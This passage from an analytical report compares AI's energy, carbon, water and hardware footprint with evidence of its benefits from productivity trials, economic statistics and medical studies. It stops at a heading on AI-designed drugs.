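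| Text query to a leading model (Aczel and colleagues) | 0.3 to over 10 Wh | How often people send the expensive kind |
| One image (Aczel and colleagues) | 2.9 Wh | Commercial services, since it comes from published benchmarks |
| One short video (Aczel and colleagues) | 0.14 to over 400 Wh | The settings that people actually choose |

The three middle figures for text are more consistent than they seem. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, Facebook researchers reported in 2022 that experiments took 10% of the company's AI electricity, training 20% and running the finished models 70%. If 0.42 Wh is the 70% used to run a model, the total is 0.6 Wh, which is Ostrovsky's figure. The match is partly luck, because Facebook's split covered recommendation systems as well as chatbots, but it shows that including development need not change the order of magnitude.

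The energy gap between generating an image and generating text depends on the text model. Aczel and colleagues write that an image takes 60 times as much energy as a short text answer, but that answer comes from a compact model and takes only a few hundredths of a watt-hour. Compared with their own figure for a ChatGPT prompt, an image takes about seven times as much.

The energy used to generate a video rises with the square of the number of frames and the square of the number of pixels per frame. Halving the frames cuts the energy to about a quarter, and halving both the width and the height cuts it to about a sixteenth. A company that makes shorter, lower-resolution clips the default can save more energy than most users could by writing fewer prompts.

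### Carbon

Researchers estimate carbon emissions by multiplying electricity use by the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Aczel and colleagues used a world average of about 420 grams and estimated 189 million tonnes of CO2e for 2025. (CO2e converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) They also report that American electricity emits 18% less carbon per kilowatt-hour than the world average, and about half of the load is American. Using the American figure for that half lowers the total to about 172 million tonnes, although accounting for China's dirtier grid and Europe's cleaner ones would change it again.

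That is close to the Öko-Institut's estimate of at least 170 million tonnes, which counts emissions from the grids that physically supply the data centres. The IEA expects emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies some 175 million today. The 2035 figure would be about 2% of global power-sector emissions. A reasonable range for all data centres today is 170 to 190 million tonnes. At a fifth of the load, AI's share would be around 35 to 40 million.

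The most detailed work is on the largest American data centres, known as hyperscale. In November 2026 a Harvard team published a study in *Nature Sustainability* of 403 of them, covering May 2024 to April 2025. Dominici (2026), the senior author, writes in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that no public list of these sites exists, so the team built its own and checked every building against satellite images. Some of the information came from a commercial database, according to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026). The team estimated each site's electricity use under several assumptions about how hard the site ran, and used Environmental Protection Agency data to assign it the carbon intensity of its regional grid.

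The data centers used an estimated 82 TWh (range 68 to 99), or 1.8% of all US electricity. They emitted about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million), about as much as Denmark. WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the same figure as 28.3 million US short tons. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity. Virginia has 142 of the sites, which used about 21 TWh. Electricity in Wyoming was more than twice as carbon-intensive as in Oregon.

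The last comparable estimate, based on 2018 data, was 23 TWh of electricity and 10.5 million tonnes of carbon emissions. If the two studies' methods are similar enough to compare, electricity use has since grown about 3.6-fold and emissions about 2.4-fold, because a cleaner grid now emits roughly a third less carbon per kilowatt-hour.

The study's range reflects uncertainty about how heavily the sites were used, but not about whether the list of sites is complete. A regional average does not capture emissions from on-site gas turbines or the marginal emissions of a new data centre. The sites also run all kinds of cloud computing, so the total is not for AI alone. The study leaves out smaller data centres. Its 403 sites account for about a third of US data-centre load, based on the Öko-Institut's figure for 2025.

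The climate journalist Emily Atkin calls the result "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount". She quotes the top of the range, 31 million tonnes, as the estimate. Atkin is right that American data centres as a whole emit more than this and have grown since April 2025. But nobody has published evidence showing how far off the figure is for the 403 sites. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that the conclusions were realistic.

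Forecasts are harder to use. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers in the US could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2e a year. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford, which took part in the research, puts their electricity use in 2030 at 220 to 532 TWh. Even dividing the highest emissions by the lowest electricity use gives only 200 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 310 at the Harvard sites. So the projection must assume much cleaner power than today's or count only part of the emissions.

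Location matters for training too. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model, are almost the same size, but training GPT-3 took three times as much electricity, on a grid with more than seven times the carbon intensity, according to figures that Rottenberg and colleagues collected. Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 30 tonnes for BLOOM.

### Clean power on contract and missed targets

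A company can count the emissions from its electricity use in two ways. If its data centre in Ohio uses 1 TWh in a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it reports 400,000 tonnes under location-based accounting. If it also contracts for 1 TWh from a solar farm in Texas, it can report zero under market-based accounting. The contract does not change how much coal and gas the Ohio grid burns, some of it at night, when the solar farm produces nothing.

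The contract still cuts emissions in Texas if the developer would not have built the solar farm without it. Technology companies signed around 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA, so they probably pay for some new capacity. Developers are also planning gas plants at data centres, mostly in the US. The IEA expects these to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, and its satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

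Rottenberg and colleagues report that, by the companies' own records, Google's emissions were 54% higher in 2024 than in 2019 and Microsoft's were 23.4% higher than in 2020. Neither total separates AI from the company's other activities. Both companies had promised to reach net zero by 2030, but Google wrote that "reducing emissions may be challenging" as it builds more AI into its products. Critics of these reports object that market-based accounting, which gives companies credit for their energy contracts, understates emissions. If so, emissions rose even after the companies had taken that credit.

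An Associated Press story carried by WGAU cites an advocacy group's finding that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose 240% between 2022 and 2025. Google's use rose by a little over 140% between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The other companies' use may have grown much faster, or the group may mean that use rose to 240% of its earlier level, an increase of 140%.

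### Why water figures differ so widely

Data centres withdrew about 5,500 billion litres of water in 2023 and consumed about 560 billion, according to IEA estimates that Rottenberg and colleagues cite. Operators and power stations returned the rest, often warmer, to the rivers and lakes it came from.

Published figures also differ in whether they count cooling at the site, water used to generate the electricity, or both. Harvard's Guidi and Dominici estimate that 472 large American data centres account for 300 billion litres a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch gives a similar share, 71%. The remaining quarter, for cooling on site, averages about 115,000 gallons a day per site, well below the 300,000 gallons that Cho gives for a standard data centre. Individual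 sites vary widely, since one with evaporative towers can use many times as much water as one with chillers.

| Source | Billion litres a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, cited by Rottenberg and colleagues | 5,500 | Withdrawal, all data centres, 2023 |
| IEA, cited by Rottenberg and colleagues | 560 | Consumption, all data centres, 2023 |
| Aczel and colleagues | 4,500 | Water footprint of the electricity only, all data centres, 2025 |
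| Salata Institute | 300 | Cooling and electricity, 472 US sites |
| Xiao and colleagues | 731–1,125 | Projected for US AI servers |

The figure from Aczel and colleagues and the IEA's withdrawal figure measure different things, though they look similar. Aczel and colleagues multiplied 448 TWh by a world average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is high partly because hydropower and bioenergy have large water footprints. American electricity needs 43% to 66% less water than that average, so using the American rate for the half of the electricity used in the United States would cut the total by between a fifth and a third.

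The projection from Xiao and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to consume about 1,200 billion litres of water in 2030, and AI servers in one country are unlikely to account for most of that. The two estimates probably have different boundaries, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

Data centers draw cooling water from the local basin, while the power plants that supply their electricity may draw water from a river in another state. Replacing cooling towers with chillers reduces local water use but increases electricity use, and therefore the water used to generate it. The change can be worthwhile in Arizona, where water is scarce, but pointless in a wet region.

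Permits and forecasts are unreliable measures of how much water a data centre uses. Aczel and colleagues report that Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit to use up to 5.5 million cubic metres a year, which doesn't show how much it uses. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million litres in 2021, a drought year, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

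Cutting carbon emissions can increase water use. Replacing coal with bioenergy reduces the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average, but increases its water footprint more than 30-fold and its land footprint about 100-fold. Brazil's electricity, which comes mostly from hydropower, has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but uses nearly three times as much water.

### Chips, minerals and waste

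Making AI hardware takes lithium, cobalt, rare earths and gallium, often from places with weak environmental oversight, where mining can deplete and pollute the water. Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI hardware could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. If this waste isn't properly recycled, the lead, cadmium and mercury in it can contaminate soil and water.

Making and transporting equipment accounts for about 30% of digital technology's emissions, and using it accounts for the other 70%, according to a 2021 review that Rottenberg and colleagues cite. These figures include phones and laptops, which sit idle most of the day. Manufacturing probably accounts for a smaller share of the emissions from an AI server that runs day and night, though that share would be larger at a site with very clean electricity. Nobody can estimate the share for AI servers with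 confidence, because manufacturers release little life-cycle data on their products.

AI's environmental impact also depends on how soon companies replace the machines. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A building wired and cooled for one generation of chips may not suit the next, which gives owners a reason to discard equipment before it fails.

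### What companies do not publish

Operators rarely disclose where their largest data centres are or how much power each one draws, so the Harvard team had to use overhead imagery. The Öko-Institut left on-site power generation out of its estimate because it lacked reliable data. No global total is based on a count of AI requests by type, so the shift from text to video and agents shows up in electricity statistics only after it has happened.

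Figures for the electricity used in training are no more reliable. OpenAI has not said how much GPT-4 took to train. Rottenberg and colleagues cite one estimate of 7.2 GWh, while Aczel and colleagues use estimates of 50 to 70 GWh, about seven to ten times as much. Aczel and colleagues extrapolated their 100 GWh figure for GPT-5 from the earlier models. Published figures can also cover only part of the electricity used. Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly took 21 GWh over nearly 31 million chip-hours, or about 0.7 kilowatts per chip. That is roughly the rated power of the chip alone, so the figure probably omits the rest of the server and the cooling.

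Developers can publish energy figures when they choose to. OpenAI, for example, reported in its documentation for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released model, that training used 2.5 GWh. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a voluntary pledge that asks companies and countries to run data centres on clean energy and to be more open about their power use, water use and emissions. Because the pledge is voluntary, the operators that publish least can decline to sign it.

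## Trials and economic statistics on productivity

Companies publish little about how much electricity their models use, but researchers have run many trials of how the models affect productivity, the output people produce per hour of work. The gains are often large on single tasks but smaller and harder to find across whole companies, and economists have so far seen little of them in national statistics.

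### Trials of single tasks

Researchers can test whether a tool helps by giving it to some workers and not others. If they choose the workers at random, a large difference in output afterwards probably comes from the tool.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant in stages, comparing agents who had it with agents still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and gave better answers, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. A first version of the study appeared in April 2023, so the assistant is several generations older than today's frontier models. The result shows that a fairly small model can be useful, but it gives little evidence of what the next tenfold increase in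 computing would add.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of an agent that answers customers by itself. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers on its shopping site Taobao either to supervise the agent or to work without it. The agent could take only standard queries, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats. On those chats average time fell by 16.8%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Across all chats, average time fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds each. By a rough calculation, more than half of that saving came from chats that people handled alone, which they finished a little faster because they had fewer conversations to handle at once.

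The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and these took 65% less time than similar chats with a human worker. When it ran into a technical problem and a worker took over, the chat took 19% longer than if a worker had handled it throughout.

Results differ more across trials with programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Among 4,867 developers, those with a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

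*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer on average when developers were allowed to use AI. The study was run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%.

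The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, so the slowdown may not apply to a beginner writing a small program. The error in the developers' estimates is harder to dismiss, because much of the evidence about AI and productivity comes from people's estimates of how much time it saves them.

METR (2026) ran the experiment again from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part the first time now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks for the same reason. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time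 on nine and 90% on the tenth, the average saving is 18%, but the trial will find only 10% if the developer withholds the tenth task.

### What company records show

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than they would have without the agents. The researchers predicted what adopters would have done from the output of engineers who never used the tools. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and splitting the same work into smaller pieces raises the number of pull requests. The researchers also work for Microsoft, and they found about twice the gain from Microsoft's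 own tool as from Anthropic's.

AI companies often publish a simpler figure, the share of their code that AI writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Pichai put Google's share at 75% of new code in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. This does not show how much more Google produces. AI's share is 75% if engineers who used to write 100 lines a day now write 25 and AI writes 75, which leaves output unchanged. It is also 75% if they still write 100 and AI adds 300, which quadruples output.

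Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It uses a better measure of success, counting a session as successful if the person achieved their goal and there was evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. That is good evidence that people without programming jobs can get working code from the tool. But the paper leaves the same gap because it doesn't show how long they would have taken without the tool or whether the code was worth having. People who tried the tool and gave up also contribute few sessions.

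Outsiders can sometimes check productivity claims. Because OpenAI develops its Codex tool in public, Epoch AI could ask three AI models how long an experienced developer would have needed to make each change unaided. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more. The estimate depends on the models' judgement, and Codex engineers are not typical workers.

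Most companies report much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in a later survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their profits. The surveys asked different questions of different firms, so the higher figure may not reflect an improvement.

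Executives' public statements are even weaker evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though AI's effect is unclear in aggregate data. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI.

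Payroll records don't rely on workers' opinions. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported benefits and new kinds of tasks, but the records showed no change in pay or hours. The paper's latest version rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even for heavy users and workers who reported large gains.

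The Danish result covers pay and hours, not output, so it does not prove that chatbots do nothing for productivity, as critics sometimes claim. Someone who finishes eight hours' work in six may spend the other two on other work for the same salary, which would raise output without changing pay or recorded hours. The result is much stronger evidence against claims that AI has already changed jobs or wages.

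### National statistics

US labour productivity in most of the private economy outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An annualised rate is what growth would be over a year if the quarter's pace continued. The first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was more than a percentage point lower. Growth over the full year, a steadier guide, was 2.4%.

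Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This difference is weak evidence that AI has raised productivity, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT appeared and the average since 1947 is 2.2%. Economists at the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects older causes. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter is unlikely to change their conclusion.

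Data centre construction can raise measured growth before anyone benefits from the computing, because national accounts count spending on new buildings and equipment as output. An assessment of whether AI is worth its costs should count that spending as a cost.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu's paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is the best-known attempt to work out the national gain from the task trials. It estimates total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

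Gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took about 20% of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of GDP, within ten years. Acemoglu averaged early trials, including the customer-support study, to estimate that AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

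The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two inputs and projects a 1.5% gain by 2035.

| | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | About 20% | About 40% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 25% at first, rising to 40% later |
| Gain | At most 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 |

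The savings estimates are close, so most of the gap comes from how much of the economy is counted as exposed. Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and this definition covers about twice as much of the economy.

The share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate matters just as much, and it depends on the price of AI, which has been falling fast. If the share were 50% instead of 23%, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of 1.4%. A forecaster who assumes low prices when estimating benefits should also assume heavier use when estimating pollution.

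Neither gain is trivial in dollar terms. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.66% is about $200 billion annually by the end of the decade. But spread over ten years, it adds only 0.07 percentage points to growth each year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its figure for the past year by 0.3 points, from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If Acemoglu is right, AI could be raising productivity as the formula predicts without the gain being visible in the national figures. The lack of a visible gain in those figures is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect, though it does count against claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

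*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula omits the most important channel, research. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI lets more scientific fields turn computing into discoveries. The effect would be far larger because growth compounds. Productivity that grows by 1% a year rises 10% in a decade, while at 2% a year it rises 22%. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but the doubling is only a possibility, and no national statistic yet shows it.

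### Why task gains may not reach the total

A company's output depends on every step in its work, so speeding up one step can make the next one the bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 software developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
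|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and they have not become 17 times faster at it. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

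This matters for the environmental argument because a model uses electricity for all the code it generates, including code that nobody releases, while the public benefits from software that people use. A 30% increase in releases is a small benefit relative to the extra computing needed for a 17-fold increase in code, unless the unreleased code is useful in some other way.

METR (2026) gives a formula for how much a bottleneck matters in AI research:

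U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The effect of faster coding on a researcher's total output depends partly on σ, which measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. Suppose a researcher spent half their time coding and AI makes that ten times faster. Output rises 1.8-fold if extra code is no substitute for other work (σ close to 0) and 5.5-fold if it substitutes easily (σ = 2). Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 for software production, which would raise output about 2-fold, and at that value even instant coding would raise it only 2.5-fold. METR does not know which value is right for AI research, so the optimists' largest forecasts depend on a value nobody has established.

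Checking AI-written code also takes time. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted into May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents writing statistical code eliminated almost all crashes and missing results, but only about half of the harder-to-notice failures in which a script runs and returns a wrong number. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students with coding agents finished tasks faster but understood their code less well, which may make later mistakes harder to find.

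Other gains may take time, because firms have to change how they divide up work before speeding up one step helps them. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that heavy spending on computers had not shown up in productivity statistics.

GDP would miss some gains even then, because it mostly counts what people pay for. It doesn't change if a free chatbot helps someone fill in a tax form in twenty minutes instead of two hours, or if the nurse in Oregon sends a clearer discharge letter and the patient takes the right dose. But GDP also doesn't subtract harms such as a neighbour's asthma, so a comparison that adds the missing benefits should add the missing harms too.

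### Measured gains and forecast gains

The critics' complaint that the benefits are speculative was fairer in early 2025 than it is now. The most careful trial of experienced programmers then showed a loss in productivity. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding up such developers more than it had a year earlier, and the Microsoft and GitHub records support this view. Many studies have now measured a gain in programming and customer support, though critics can reasonably dispute its size.

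How fast AI's productivity benefit is growing is much less certain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the 2025 trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

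For whole firms and countries, the gains are still mostly forecasts. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, although nine in ten had seen no effect in the previous three. They may be right, since the tools have improved quickly, but the 1.4% is not a measured gain.

The evidence is also always somewhat out of date. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Findings of no effect may therefore understate the impact of current agents. The newest gains should be compared with energy figures for agents, not for chatbots.

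Decisions about further computing depend on how much frontier models add over smaller ones, but few trials measure this. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial that ended in August 2026, compares them. Employees of an Indian IT company worked on programming tasks with no AI, with only Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, or with a choice of models that included the larger Sonnet and Opus. Hidden tests graded their code. If the larger models add little, most of the productivity gain is available with much less computing. A large difference would be some of the first direct evidence that workers benefit from the bigger models and the data centres that run them.

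## Trials and research results in medicine and science

In medicine, as in programming, it is unclear how much the largest models add, though the promised benefit in medicine is saving lives. Studies deserve more weight the more directly they measure patients' health, so a trial that counts cancers is better evidence than a simulation that counts correct diagnoses, even if the model scores highly.

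### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers have tested AI in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, where the review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, commercial software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

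*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, with no significant rise in false alarms.

The final results, published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), concern the cancers that screening misses. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which works out to about 82 and 93 women.

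News reports described a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference is 11 women, and a rough calculation from the two counts puts the true effect anywhere between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test only whether the AI method was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the usual one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it passed. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, which is even less certain because it rests on fewer women.

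The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. About 74 more women in the AI group had cancer found at screening, but only 11 fewer had an interval cancer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found more than two years later, or never. The expert panel expects a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small tumours grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and treating those does harm. The trial has not shown that using AI in screening reduces deaths.

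The software, Transpara, is a specialised model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model that usually runs on a single graphics processor. The women had their scans between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), so most had them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

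### Language models in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on a frontier model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most capable general-purpose models when it came out in 2024. Each time an officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

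*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI support tool. Independent physicians who read the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Errors were still common. The paper's figures imply a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 55% without it and 48% with it. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. Because the physicians judged care from written notes, some of the measured improvement may reflect better note-taking.

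*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

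The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the two groups attended different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The plausible range runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one would be hard to detect because treatment fails for only 2% of patients. Showing a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

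Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the AI tool. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes this result fairly, but better-rated decisions do not necessarily lead to better health.

The 14-day limit may also hide some benefits. A clinical officer called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more than Penda did, because Penda already audited its officers' work, but clinics without reliable electronic records might gain nothing.

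The computing took very little money or energy. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's cost at $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 saved on antibiotics. If OpenAI had spent all four cents on electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the model would have used 0.4 kWh per patient. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would take 160 MWh, about as much as 15 American households use in a year. The true figure is probably far lower, because a handful of calls to the model at 0.6 Wh each would use only about 3 Wh per patient.

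### Real records and simulated patients

Most claims that AI diagnoses better than doctors come from studies in which no patient's care depended on the answer. The more realistic studies use real patient records. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They gave it past cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

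Microsoft's study of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, reports a wider gap. In the main test, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

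In the evaluation described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the doctor or AI system sees a short description of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the information requested. If the patient's real doctors never ran a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Each test adds to an estimated bill, and a third model judges the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO is a frontier model instructed to play a panel of five doctors, including one who must argue against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests.

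Most of the accuracy in the preprint came from the frontier model. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the panel. The panel's clearer benefit was cutting the average bill for tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Running the model cost about $0.15 a case.

The simulation omits much of what makes diagnosis hard. Journal editors choose such cases because they are puzzling, and none of the patients is healthy or has a trivial complaint. In a clinic, most patients have something common, and a system that is good at spotting rare diseases can do harm by suspecting them too often. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare illness, and a system flags 80% of those patients and 5% of everyone else. It flags 8 people who have the illness and about 500 who don't, many of whom will then have needless tests. A simulation made up entirely of difficult cases cannot measure that harm.

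The simulation also left out frightened patients who forget a symptom and doctors who notice that someone is short of breath. The physicians in the preprint were mostly family doctors working alone by text. In practice they would refer such cases to specialists, but Microsoft did not compare its system with specialist teams. Nobody received treatment, so the study does not show whether more accurate diagnoses would have improved anyone's health.

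A study Microsoft plans at Beth Israel will soon make some of this easier to judge. Real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them separately. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, says the researchers will test how well the tool triages people in emergency waiting rooms.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

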